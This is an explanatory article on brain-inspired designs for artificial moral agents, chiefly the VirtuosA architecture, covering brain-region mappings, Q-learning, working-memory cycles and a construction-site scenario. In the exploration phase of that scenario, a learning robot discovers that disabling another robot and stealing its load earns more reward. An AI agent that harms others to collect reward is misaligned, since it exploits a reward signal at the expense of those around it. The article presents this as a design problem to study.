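# Brain-inspired architectures for artificial moral agents: habit, emotion, reward and executive control as robot modules

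## The brain systems and the robot designs involved

Brain-inspired architectures for artificial moral agents are robot software designs with separate modules named after brain regions. *The Anatomy of moral agency* (Crook and Corneli, 2021) proposes VirtuosA, a design for robots that learn virtues such as kindness. It has one module each for habit (the basal ganglia), long-term reward (the striatum), emotion (the amygdala) and executive control (the lateral prefrontal cortex). Each pairing is a mapping, which is a designer's claim that a software module does the job of a named brain region. Neuroscience can support or undermine that claim, but a robot built on an accurate mapping could still behave badly.

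### Moral agents and cognitive architectures

An artificial moral agent is a program or robot designed to behave morally, or at least to avoid behaving immorally. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) takes a broad definition like this from earlier work, one that considers only behaviour. *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents* (Cervantes, López and Cervantes, 2020) uses the term more narrowly. It follows the philosopher James Moor, who sorted machines into four classes. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions happen to help or harm people. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because it cannot tell right from wrong, but its engineers made sure it pays out the correct sum. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical information to make judgements. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will,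 and Moor holds that only human beings qualify. Cervantes and colleagues use "artificial moral agent" only for the explicit class. The wider definition suits brain-inspired designs better, because a robot that has learned a habit of kindness may act on it without making any judgement.

Research on artificial moral agents is called machine ethics. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's computational branch as integrating moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making.

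A cognitive architecture is a set of software components (memories, learning rules, a cycle for choosing the next action) that its designers intend to support many kinds of thought and action. The components stay the same from task to task, while their contents change. A chess program is not a cognitive architecture, because it does only one task. Well-known examples include Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, and Cervantes and colleagues cite a 2018 count of several hundred built over forty years. If the same components can support many kinds of thought, a robot may not need a special moral component. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) argued roughly this in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. They held that LIDA, a model of human cognition developed by Franklin's team that selects an action five to ten times a second, could make many moral decisions with the same machinery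 it uses for other decisions, taking many cycles for harder ones.

### Why some designers turned to the brain

Much of machine ethics has started from a moral theory, such as Kant's categorical imperative or utilitarianism, and looked for an algorithm that applies it. Crook and Corneli point out that a rule like "do not cause harm" is easy to write, but somebody must then decide whether a robot may hurt one person to prevent a greater harm, and nobody can write down all the grey areas in advance. Wallach and colleagues add that applying almost any moral theory is computationally difficult, because a machine needs knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of its actions, and a way to tell whether it has enough information to stop looking. Stenseke argues that static rules cope badly with the particulars of a situation and with changing customs, both of which a learning system could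 in principle pick up from experience.

These arguments support learning, but a designer could accept all of them and still train a single large network with no brain-like parts such as an artificial amygdala. The case for copying the brain needs a further premise, and Wallach and colleagues supply one: human cognition is the only model anyone has of general intelligence or moral decision-making, though they allow for some prosocial behaviour in animals. They concede that a machine could perform as well as people without working the way people do, so the premise only makes the brain a sensible place to look for ideas.

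By then, designers could also draw on brain research. Plebe, in *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (2014), describes the evidence on moral cognition as scarce and patchy until 2001, when Joshua Greene and colleagues used brain imaging explicitly to study it, scanning volunteers while they judged dilemmas. This work led to the dual-process theory of moral judgement, which contrasts quick emotional responses with slower reasoning. Two findings from the following years shaped Plebe's design. Researchers found no single moral module in the brain, and the areas that became active during moral reasoning were largely ones already linked to emotion and ordinary decision-making. Stenseke, drawing on a later review, similarly describes morality as relying on a diverse, decentralised network, with different regions engaged in different contexts.

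This is convenient for a robot designer because existing models of emotion and choice could serve as starting points. But it fits poorly with any plan to give each brain region only one job.

### The anatomy in outline

The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain, beneath the folded outer sheet called the cortex. Their main input area is the striatum, which consists of the caudate, the putamen and the ventral striatum. Most of the cortex sends signals to the striatum. These signals pass through other parts of the basal ganglia to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, which sends signals back to the cortex. These connections form a set of loops. The basal ganglia influence which actions go ahead, but the details of a movement originate elsewhere.

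The amygdala lies outside the core of these loops but connects with the striatum and the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. Three areas of the prefrontal cortex matter for robot designs.

| Structure | Where it lies | The job it usually gets in one line |
|---|---|---|
| Caudate | A curved body with a long tail, deep in each hemisphere | Learning and choosing actions by their results |
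| Putamen | A rounded mass to the outer side of the caudate | Well-practised, automatic action |
| Ventral striatum | The lower front of the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens | Reward and motivation |
| Amygdala | An almond-shaped cluster of nuclei inside each temporal lobe | Learning what is threatening or important |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | The outer side of the frontal lobe | Executive control: holding a goal in mind and overriding stronger responses |
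| Orbitofrontal cortex | The underside of the frontal lobe, above the eye sockets | Representing the expected value of outcomes |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | The lower part of the inner surface, where the hemispheres face each other | Comparing different kinds of value |

Two pairs of brain region names cause confusion because they overlap. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, so a design with a separate module for each represents the striatum twice. Researchers also draw the line between the orbitofrontal and ventromedial areas in different places, so the same tissue may be called medial orbitofrontal cortex in one study and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in another.

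Plebe's model shows how the jobs listed in the table can be combined. The orbitofrontal cortex represents what an object is worth, a loop with the ventral striatum strengthens positive values, the amygdala supplies negative ones, and the ventromedial area weighs the two and makes the choice. Plebe calls his version of the ventral striatum a crude simplification and names the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus among the areas he left out. The table is also simplified, because every region in it does more than the job listed and shares that job with other regions.

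### Learning from reward

Several of the mappings use reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. For a robot that carries parcels along a corridor, the *state* is its situation at a given moment, that is, where it stands and whether it has a parcel. Its *actions* are the moves open to it, such as stepping forward or putting the parcel down. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to events, perhaps 10 for a delivery and 0 for everything else.

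Most rewards arrive late, so the program has to compare a reward now with a reward later. It does this by *discounting*: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a delivery worth 10 on the third step counts for 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. A γ near 0 makes a program that cares for almost nothing beyond the next step.

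The robot cannot see this sum in advance. In one common method, Q-learning, it keeps a *stored action value* Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s: its current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then chooses well. After each step the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value of any action in that state, and α is a learning rate that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the robot had expected and the reward it received plus what it can now expect. Suppose "step forward" has a stored value of 4. The robot steps forward, receives no reward, and reaches a state whose best action has a stored value of 10. With γ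 at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and with α at 0.5, the stored value rises to 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. Over many trips, the value of a delivery spreads backwards to the steps that lead up to it.

The robot must also explore by sometimes trying an action that does not have the highest stored value, or it will never discover a better route. The calculation includes no moral considerations, so if shoving a person aside gets the parcel delivered sooner, the stored value of shoving goes up unless the designer penalizes it.

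### Model-free and model-based learning

Q-learning is model-free. It estimates the value of each action from past rewards without predicting the action's consequences. Model-based learning builds up knowledge of what leads to what, then chooses by predicting and comparing the consequences of each option.

A drive home from work shows the difference between model-free and model-based learning. A commuter has turned left at the same junction for years, and it has always been the quick way. One evening the radio reports that the bridge on that road has closed. A purely model-free learner would still turn left, because the stored value of turning left reflects hundreds of good journeys and would fall only after the learner experienced delays. A model-based learner with a map of the town would work out that the left turn now leads to a closed bridge and would go right on the first evening. However,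 this calculation takes time and depends on an accurate map, whereas looking up a stored value is quick and needs no map.

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, brought this distinction into moral psychology. Much research in that field had contrasted "emotional" with "rational" processes, a division that even its main proponents recognised had shortcomings. Cushman instead proposed two algorithms, one that assigns value to actions themselves based on past experience and one that derives value from a causal model of their outcomes. Their advantage is that both are exactly defined, unlike "emotion" and "reason".

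Habit overlaps with model-free learning, and deliberation with model-based learning, but they are not the same. A habit is an action that a situation triggers and that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. Model-free learning can produce such an action, as the commuter's left turn shows, but so can repetition alone, which strengthens the link between a situation and a response without storing any value. People often deliberate by applying a rule or arguing over a principle, without forecasting consequences, and a brain or a computer can run a model-based forecast quickly and without anything like conscious reflection. Goal-directed action, meaning action chosen because its expected outcome is wanted now, is closer to model-based learning than deliberation is, but like habit, it is a kind of behaviour, not an algorithm.

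### What four kinds of evidence can show

Neuroscientists attach jobs to regions by four main methods, and a mapping is only as good as the method behind it.

Brain damage is the oldest source of evidence about what brain regions do. If people lose an ability when they lose a region, the region (or something passing through it) was probably necessary for that ability. The famous case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe in 1848, though few records of his behaviour survive. A later case is stronger evidence because the change was reversed. A schoolteacher began to behave in sexually inappropriate ways while a tumour grew at the base of his orbitofrontal cortex, and stopped after surgeons removed it. But injuries and tumours do not follow anatomical borders. They also cut fibres that lead to other regions,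 and the rest of the brain adapts to the damage. Even when damage removes an ability, it does not show which computation the missing tissue performed.

Brain imaging dominates the study of moral judgement because it works in healthy people. The usual technique, functional magnetic resonance imaging, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds, in small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons. It can show that activity in a region rises when people consider a dilemma, but not that they need the region to reach their verdict. Inferring a mental state from brain activity is riskier still. Activity in the amygdala, for example, does not prove that a person felt fear, since the amygdala responds to many other things.

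Brain stimulation can provide evidence of cause because the experimenter alters brain activity instead of only observing it. A magnetic coil over the scalp, or a weak current through it, briefly changes activity in the cortex underneath, and the experimenter looks for a change in behaviour. Stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex, for example, has changed how often people accept unfair offers. However, the effects spread to connected areas, and the standard techniques reach the surface of the brain far better than its depths. The striatum and the amygdala, half of what a VirtuosA-style design tries to copy, are therefore largely out of range in healthy volunteers. Surgeons do place electrodes in the basal ganglia of some patients with Parkinson's disease, but the basal ganglia of these patients are not healthy.

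Electrode recordings in animals give by far the finest detail, picking up single neurons millisecond by millisecond. Much of what is known about reward signals comes from such recordings. So does the finding Plebe cites for his orbitofrontal module, that some neurons there respond differently to the sight of an object depending on the taste reward it brings. Recording alone shows only correlation, so researchers often combine it with methods that switch neurons on or off. A larger limitation is that the animals work for juice or food. A modeller who applies these results to kindness or theft assumes that the circuits that process the value of fruit also process the value of a decent act, and evidence for that assumption has to come from the coarser human methods.

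### A short chronology

- 2004 and 2008: GAGE and ANDREA, neural models of emotion and decision-making without a moral task, on which Plebe later drew.
- 2010: LIDA's moral model, from Wallach and colleagues.
- 2013: Cervantes's model, which Cervantes, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *A biologically inspired computational model of Moral Decision Making for autonomous agents*, presented at a conference; a journal version followed in 2016.
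- 2014: Plebe's neural model, with a journal version the next year from Plebe (2015), in *Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour*.
- 2021: VirtuosA, from Crook and Corneli.
- By January 2025: empathy models built from spiking networks, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses as biological neurons do. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites two, one by Feng, Zeng and Lu and one by Zhao and colleagues.

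## VirtuosA: a robot design with a module for each brain system

VirtuosA's design starts from a Christian account of the human self by Dallas Willard, an American philosopher who wrote several books on Christian character. Crook and Corneli take the parts of the self that Willard listed, then look for brain regions that support similar functions and propose software to do the same jobs in a robot. The combination of theology and computing fits Crook's training. The University of Oxford's profile *Nigel Crook* lists a doctorate in explainable intelligent machines and a diploma in biblical and theological studies.

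Crook and Corneli chose virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than rules or consequences, because they think most behaviour comes from character without any deliberation. Even when people do deliberate, under whatever moral theory, the decisions they repeat become "compiled" into their character. Character also limits which actions come to mind, since few people who go into a bank for cash consider robbing it. Similarly, the robot can choose only from actions that its modules have proposed.

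### Willard's six dimensions of the self

Willard divides a person into thought, feeling, choice, body, social context and soul. In Renovaré's *Goodness from the depths of our beings*, an essay partly taken from his book *Renovation of the Heart*, thought covers images, concepts and judgements, and feeling covers sensations and emotions. Choice, which Willard also calls the heart, the will or the spirit, is the executive centre of a life. He compares it to the head of a company that never follows instructions exactly. A person can sincerely want to do right and still do wrong, because the other parts of the self do not cooperate.

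The soul joins the other parts of the self into one life. Willard (1998), in *Spiritual Disciplines, Spiritual Formation and the Restoration of the Soul*, compares it to the computer at the centre of a car factory or, more crudely, to the timer in a dishwasher. Crook and Corneli highlight two of its abilities. It absorbs repeated movements, thoughts and emotional reactions, so that a person later responds without deliberating. It also sets which parts of the self take priority. If someone regularly acts on emotion, emotion will take priority whenever similar circumstances arise.

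In the same article, Willard insists that the soul is not a physical entity, although the comparison with a computer makes it sound easy to program. A reader who agrees with him could not accept that the basal ganglia are the soul. Crook and Corneli claim less, mapping only the functions of each dimension to brain areas that support equivalent functions. VirtuosA depends on Willard's division of the self being useful, but not on any view of what a soul is made of.

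### From the self to brain regions and software

Crook and Corneli divide the soul into an ability to absorb patterns and an ability to set priorities. The first becomes a "habit centre" in the basal ganglia, with one module for automatic thoughts (the caudate) and one for automatic actions (the putamen). The second becomes a set of weights, one for each module, with no corresponding brain region. They merge thought and feeling into a single dimension with three modules: a thought centre, a reward centre and an emotion centre. Choice becomes the executive centre. Social context covers the other agents nearby and a module that tracks the robot's attachments to them. The body covers the sensors, the memories and the controller that drives the motors.

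| Module | Brain region | Willard's dimension | Proposed software | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic thoughts | Caudate | Soul | Associative memory network | Adds the idea that has usually followed the current one |
| Automatic actions | Putamen | Soul | Recurrent neural network | Supplies and starts the actions that have achieved a goal before |
| Reward centre | Striatum | Thought and feeling | Q-learning | Estimates the future reward an idea will bring |
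| Emotion centre | Amygdala | Thought and feeling | Evaluation function or regression model | Tags an idea as positive or negative |
| Executive centre | Lateral prefrontal cortex | Choice | Associative memory network, with an evaluation function or regression model | Proposes new goals, directs attention, starts actions |
| Thought centre | Frontal lobe | Thought and feeling | Symbolic reasoning with hand-written rules, stored cases or semantic networks | Reasons from the idea that has attention |
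| Social attachment | Orbitofrontal cortex | Social context | Knowledge base or database | Moves the robot towards or away from other agents |

An associative memory network is a neural network that produces one stored pattern when it receives another, much as a smell can bring back a place. A recurrent neural network feeds its activity back into itself, which lets it produce sequences, such as the moves that take a robot across a room. A regression model predicts a number from a set of inputs. Crook and Corneli list a recurrent network for the module that handles automatic actions, but later describe that module as an associative network.

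The emotion centre learns to predict the immediate reward that an idea will lead to, while the reward centre predicts reward over the long run. The emotion centre therefore behaves like a Q-learner with a discount factor γ of 0. The design represents an emotion as a single positive or negative number, so it has no separate representations of fear, pity or anger.

The executive centre also differs from the will it is modelled on. For Willard, as Crook and Corneli describe him, the will is the source of a person's originality and freedom. VirtuosA's executive centre can propose new goals, but it acts on values supplied from outside the module by either a programmer or a mentor. The design doesn't specify which.

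Some of the regions also overlap. The frontal lobe contains both the lateral prefrontal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, so the thought centre's region includes those of two other modules. The habit and reward centres share the striatum, but Crook and Corneli cite a chapter on the ventral striatum for their reward centre, so on a charitable reading reward belongs there and the two centres' regions don't overlap. These anatomical overlaps don't affect the software, because the modules are separate programs.

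### One cycle of working memory

The modules communicate through a shared store that Crook and Corneli call conscious working memory. They suggest building it as a blackboard architecture, an old AI design in which separate programs post items to a common store and respond to each other's posts. They call each item an "idea", which in their example is either a goal (a state of the world to achieve) or an action.

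Each idea has an *activation*, a number that measures how strongly it competes for attention. Only one idea has attention at a time. Suppose a delivery robot finds a broken robot in its path. Its sensors update perceptual memory, a list of numbers that describes the situation. At the start of the cycle, the executive centre can switch attention to an idea that fits the robot's values, such as the goal of repairing the broken robot. This raises the idea's activation in proportion to the executive centre's weight.

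The idea in focus then prompts the other modules. The automatic-thoughts module adds the idea that has usually come next in this situation, the thought centre adds the results of its reasoning, and the automatic-actions module adds a sequence of moves if it has one that achieves the goal. Each new idea starts with an activation proportional to the weight of the module that proposed it. The emotion centre tags the idea as positive or negative, and the reward centre attaches an estimate of future reward.

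Ideas without attention lose activation each cycle. If no module is holding attention on something, attention passes at the end of the cycle to the idea with the highest activation. When an action has attention, the executive centre or the automatic-actions module can start it.

A module with a high weight therefore produces ideas that start out strong, and it can strengthen any idea it attends to. Crook and Corneli describe a robot with a low executive weight as "weak willed", because its executive centre has to work hard to keep attention on a virtuous goal.

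The emotion centre and reward centre attach numbers to each idea, but Crook and Corneli give no rule for how those numbers change its activation. Taken literally, their description means that an idea tagged with a large negative number could still win if a heavily weighted module proposed it. The numbers could influence behaviour through the executive centre, which learns to favour a goal with a high expected reward in the construction-site story below. A programmer would have to write the missing rule, and the robot's behaviour would depend heavily on it.

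### A worked example with illustrative numbers

Crook and Corneli give no values for weights, decay or activation. The numbers here are invented to show how the mechanism behaves.

Suppose the habit centre has a weight of 0.8 and proposes stealing another robot's load. The idea enters working memory with an activation of 0.8 and loses a fifth of its current activation each cycle. The executive centre proposes helping instead. That idea enters with an activation equal to the executive centre's weight and gains that amount again in each cycle that the executive centre holds attention on it.

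| Cycles elapsed | Habit idea | Kind idea, executive weight 0.2 | Kind idea, executive weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.20 | **0.30** |

The kind idea takes the lead after two cycles with a weight of 0.2, and after five with a weight of 0.05. Until then, the executive centre has to keep attention on it continuously. If that attention lapses, it passes to the stronger idea and the robot may start to steal. A low weight therefore leaves the robot at risk of stealing for longer, however good its values are.

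The example makes the executive centre's task easier by assuming that the habit centre proposes stealing only once. But the other robot is still there with its load, so the habit centre could post the idea again every cycle. If that kept the habit idea at 0.8, the kind idea would need four cycles to overtake it with a weight of 0.2, and sixteen with a weight of 0.05.

### How the weights feed back on themselves

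Over long periods, a module's weight rises in proportion to how often the robot carries out that module's ideas, so small differences can grow. This is how VirtuosA represents the soul taking on the character of past choices.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two nearly identical robots must each act after three cycles, when the habit idea has fallen to about 0.41. In the first robot, the executive centre has a weight of 0.11, so the kind idea has reached 0.44 and the robot helps. In the second, the weight is 0.10, so the kind idea has reached only 0.40 and the robot steals. If each act adds 0.01 to the weight of the module that proposed it, then after ten such encounters the first robot has an executive weight of 0.21 and a habit weight of 0.80. The second still has an executive weight of 0.10, but its habit weight has risen to 0.90, so the kind idea is further from winning than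 it was at the start.

People do seem to fall into good and bad patterns of behaviour this way, as Willard would recognise, but for an engineer it is a stability problem. Crook and Corneli give no upper limit on a weight. They describe the weighting as "distributed" across the modules, which may mean that the total is fixed. If so, any weight one module gained would be taken from the others, and the robots would diverge faster.

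It is also unclear which module should get credit for an act. The executive centre may propose the goal of repairing a robot, while the automatic-actions module supplies the moves that achieve it. If the module that supplied the moves gains weight, the automatic-actions module gains from nearly every practised action, including those the executive centre initiated.

A heavily weighted habit centre can support good behaviour as well as bad. Weights belong to modules, so once helping has become a habit, the weight that used to favour stealing favours helping. However, the executive centre's ideas then lead to action less often, its share of the influence falls, and the robot is less able to break the next bad habit.

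### The construction site

Crook and Corneli illustrate the design with a story set on a construction site, represented as a nine-by-nine grid. Robots collect building supplies at one point and deliver them to their own drop-off points for a reward. The story follows a novice robot, R1, through three phases.

R1 starts the mentoring phase with no knowledge of its task. A mentor robot, M, which a human may operate remotely, shows it how to collect and deliver supplies. The social attachment module starts with a weak bond to M and posts a weak goal of being near it. R1 receives a small reward whenever it happens to be next to M, and the reward and emotion centres learn to expect this. As the bond strengthens, following M becomes one of R1's first habits. The automatic-thoughts module learns to propose the goal of being near M, the automatic-actions module learns the moves, and the executive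 centre starts to hold attention on the goal because being near M predicts further reward.

M then leaves, and R1 enters the exploration phase, where it learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. A second robot, R2, arrives with its own deliveries to make. R1 discovers what Crook and Corneli call mugging. If R1 bumps into R2 while R2 is carrying supplies, R2 stops working for a while and R1 can take the load.

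Mugging R2 is more rewarding for R1 than waiting for new supplies because it is quicker. Suppose, again for illustration, that a delivery is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. If R1 walks to the collection point, waits for supplies and delivers them on the twelfth step, the delivery is worth 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.1, at the outset. If it robs R2 and delivers on the fifth step, the delivery is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. While R2 is disabled, it also cannot compete for supplies. Once R2 recovers and goes back to work, R1 can rob it again, and with repetition mugging becomes a habit.

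This part of the story is plausible because reinforcement learning programs often find ways to earn reward that their designers did not foresee. A penalty for collisions would discourage mugging, but Crook and Corneli want a robot that can learn better behaviour from example.

The third phase is the development of virtue. M returns just after R1 has disabled R2 again. R1's attachment makes it follow M and observe. M collects some supplies, goes over to R2, repairs it and hands over the load, and R2 makes its delivery and receives its reward. At each step R1 "imagines" doing the same, meaning that it sets itself a goal of acting that way in similar circumstances. R1 becomes more attached to R2 and associates greater short-term and long-term rewards with helping. At first R1 still mugs R2 out of habit, but after enough examples from M, helping replaces mugging. This happens sooner if the executive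 centre has a high weight.

### Which assumptions do the work

Crook and Corneli report no implementation of VirtuosA, and the construction-site story describes what they expect to happen and is not based on a simulation. They say they are following early work on LIDA, which also set out the main components before committing to details. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it means the outcome of the third phase depends on several assumptions.

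R1 has to become attached to a good mentor, but in the story it becomes attached to M because M is a source of reward, regardless of how well M behaves. If M had spent the first phase demonstrating profitable robberies, R1 would have become just as attached to it. The design therefore depends on the people who choose or operate the mentor. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) raises the same problem for every design that learns from moral exemplars, since somebody has to choose the exemplars and people disagree about who is virtuous. It also reports the philosopher William Bauer's objection that such a machine will only be as virtuous as those it copies and may miss principles they neglect. Govindarajulu and colleagues, whose work Stenseke surveys, propose that a machine pick its own exemplars using a formal version of admiration, which it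 would feel towards somebody whose actions repeatedly triggered a positive response. The choice would then depend on what the exemplar does, but also on which outcomes the machine already treats as desirable.

The design depends most on the assumption that watching M help makes helping rewarding to R1. Crook and Corneli write that the states M brings about become more desirable to R1 the more R1 observes them. Ordinary Q-learning does not do this, because R1 would learn only from its own rewards, and when M repairs R2, R2 gets the reward for the delivery. R1 does receive a reward for being near M, but this could teach it to stay close to M during repairs rather than to value helping, and the reward stops when M leaves.

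A programmer could fill the gap by adding a bonus for reaching any state in which R1 had seen M, or by using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour the rewards they appear to be pursuing. Either method would have to raise R1's expected reward for helping above its expected reward for a robbery, which is about 6.6. Either would also need a way to tell which features of the scene mattered to M, because R1 saw a repair, a handover and a delivery, but also saw M stand on particular squares.

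The old habit also has to fade. Crook and Corneli say that plans for mugging lose activation over time, as ideas in working memory do. But this decay affects only one idea on one occasion. The habit itself is stored in the connections of the habit centre's networks, so the habit centre can post the same idea at full strength the next time R2 comes past with a load. To remove the habit, R1 would need to retrain those networks, presumably by acting differently many times. To act differently even once, it has to override the habit in working memory, which depends heavily on the executive centre's weight.

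Finally, kindness has to carry over to other situations. Crook and Corneli state that they assume habits learned in one version of the scenario will generalise to others. A robot whose network was trained on repairing R2 might also help a robot that is stuck or a person who has dropped something, or it might learn only to approach a machine that has stopped moving. Generalisation is uncertain even in people. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal, and found that honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another.

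If all of these assumptions held, R1 would reliably help R2, but that might not count as kindness. In the essay published by Renovaré, Willard warns that people who try to become loving by acting patiently and kindly soon fail, because the readiness to seek another's good has to come first. VirtuosA works in the opposite direction, from copied actions to a settled disposition. That is closer to Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just things. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* links the modern revival of virtue ethics to the idea that human action is inherently intentional, and a routine that runs whenever R2 breaks down may not seem intentional. VirtuosA's design partly addresses this objection, because its automatic actions serve a goal in working memory. R1 would at least be repairing R2 to get it working again.

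Crook and Corneli redescribe existing programs in VirtuosA's terms instead of reporting results. One is Generous Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The strategy starts by cooperating and returns cooperation with cooperation. After a betrayal it still cooperates with probability 1 − c/b, where c is the cost and b the benefit, so with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 it cooperates two times in three. Crook and Corneli assign the opening move to the executive centre, the responses to the thought centre and the ratio c/b to the reward centre. The labels fit, but the three-line program works just as well without them.

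They also argue that VirtuosA can accommodate rival moral theories. A designer could put rules in the thought centre, measures of good and bad outcomes in the reward and emotion centres, and case-by-case judgement in the executive centre. This flexibility is useful in a framework that others might build on, but it also makes the design hard to test, because any bad behaviour could be blamed on the choice of weights rather than on the design itself.

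### Later work

Neither Crook nor anyone else appears to have published a working VirtuosA since 2021. Crook returned to the subject in a self-published book, *Rise of the Moral Machine* (2022). His Oxford Brookes University staff page, *Professor Nigel Crook*, lists GenEthics, a project that ran from May to October 2023 with about £55,000 of public money, but no implementation of VirtuosA. Parts of the page look several years old, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists.

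Other researchers have built virtuous agents without copying the brain's layout. Stenseke claims the first technical implementation, a population of simulated agents that must balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper. Neural networks represent the virtues, and an agent adjusts them according to whether its last action brought it closer to a goal that represents flourishing. The designer has to define that goal, but nobody has to choose an exemplar because the agents learn without a mentor. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated an elder-care robot whose character an operator can tune to suit its workplace.

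A third approach, affinity-based reinforcement learning, addresses the problem R1 faces when robbery pays better than helping. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The designer writes down how often a virtuous agent would choose each action, and the program then maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected reward, L is the average squared difference between the program's own action probabilities and the virtuous ones, and λ sets how much that difference costs. With λ at 0 the program pursues reward alone. As λ rises, it gives up more reward to stay close to the virtuous pattern. In a simulation inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector, the program chose the honest action more often as λ increased. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, note that earlier demonstrations of the method used only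 grid worlds and toy problems, and they move it to a more complex game with two players.

λ does openly what VirtuosA expects from attachment and a strong executive centre, which is to make the robot forgo reward for the sake of a pattern of conduct. The price is that a person has to write the pattern down, and Ghasemi and Crowley expect this to be difficult in complex settings. A robot that learned from a mentor could avoid that work. Ghasemi and Crowley see promise in such learning, even from imperfect exemplars, but they present it as a research programme that nobody has yet carried through.

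They also propose tests that would suit VirtuosA. One replaces the agent's partners with unfamiliar ones, and another changes the incentives so that the virtuous action is no longer to the agent's advantage. On the construction site, an experimenter could let R1 learn to help R2, then permanently remove M, bring in a robot that R1 had never met, and double the reward for stolen supplies.

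## What it means to map a brain region onto a software module

A designer who names a software module after a brain region may be using the name only as a label, or may be claiming that the module and the region share a function, an algorithm or their wiring. These three claims roughly follow a scheme by David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

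### Four grades of mapping

| Grade | What the designer claims | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared label | The module has the region's name | Assigning a ratio of cost to benefit to the "reward centre" | Nothing |
| Shared function | The module does the region's job | An emotion centre that tags ideas as good or bad, as the amygdala supposedly does | People without a working amygdala who tag things as other people do |
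| Shared algorithm | The module does the job by the same steps | A reward centre that learns from reward prediction errors | Neurons that respond to a reward equally whether or not the animal expected it |
| Shared wiring | The module has the same parts, connected in the same way | The simulated basal ganglia in Spaun, a large brain model | A pathway in the model that anatomists cannot find in the brain |

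If a brain region's name is only a label for a software module, it implies no predictions, so no experiment can count against it. Crook and Corneli assign the ratio c/b in Generous Tit-for-Tat to the reward centre, but they do not suggest that anyone would find it in the striatum.

Functions and algorithms are easy to confuse because different algorithms can compute the same function. Suppose a robot has received rewards of 10, 0 and 8 from the same shelf. One program stores all three numbers and averages them, which gives 6. Another keeps a running estimate instead, which starts at 10, moves halfway towards 0 to reach 5, then moves a third of the way towards 8 to reach 6. The robot would behave identically with either program, but only the second calculates prediction errors (−10, then 3). To find out which program the brain resembles, a researcher has to look in the brain for a signal that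 behaves like those errors.

The claim that a software module shares a brain region's wiring is the strongest one only if the module also runs the same algorithm. A network with the right connections but the wrong connection strengths could compute something quite different.

Most of VirtuosA's mappings are claims that a brain region and a software module serve the same function. The reward centre mapping comes closest to a claim that they also use the same algorithm, because Q-learning uses a specific error signal that neuroscientists can look for in the brain.

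### The argument for copying a region

A designer who copies a brain region to make a robot behave better relies on four premises:

1. The region performs some function, F.
2. F can be separated from the rest of the brain.
3. The module computes F.
4. F contributes to good conduct in a robot as it does in a person.

If all four hold, adding the module should help the robot behave well. But F has to mean the same thing throughout, which is hard to achieve. If F is "making repeated actions automatic", the basal ganglia contribute to it and a simple lookup table computes it, but a function described this loosely gives little reason to expect good conduct. A fuller description would cover how slowly human habits form, what triggers them and how effort interrupts them. That function plausibly matters to how people behave, but it is much harder to show that one brain region or one module performs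 all of it.

### Reading functions off brain scans

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, such as inferring fear from an active amygdala. A designer might use it to conclude that a moral robot needs an emotion module because moral dilemmas activate a region that handles emotion.

How far the inference can be trusted depends on how often the region is active for other reasons. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack worked out an example using a database of published imaging results. An area of the left frontal lobe long associated with language was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that did not. For somebody who began with even odds that a task involved language, seeing activity there should raise the probability to

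0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69

That is weak evidence, even though this is one of the best-known pairings of region and function. It should raise a 10% probability to only about 20%.

The inference is weak because most regions take part in several functions and most functions involve several regions. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, faced this problem when they needed one region for each of five functions. They searched for terms such as "motor", "learning" and "WM" (working memory) in a tool that combines thousands of published scans. The resulting maps overlapped substantially, so they used a program to find the cut-offs that gave the largest regions without overlap. This was reasonable for their experiment, but the cut-offs created the clean borders between regions.

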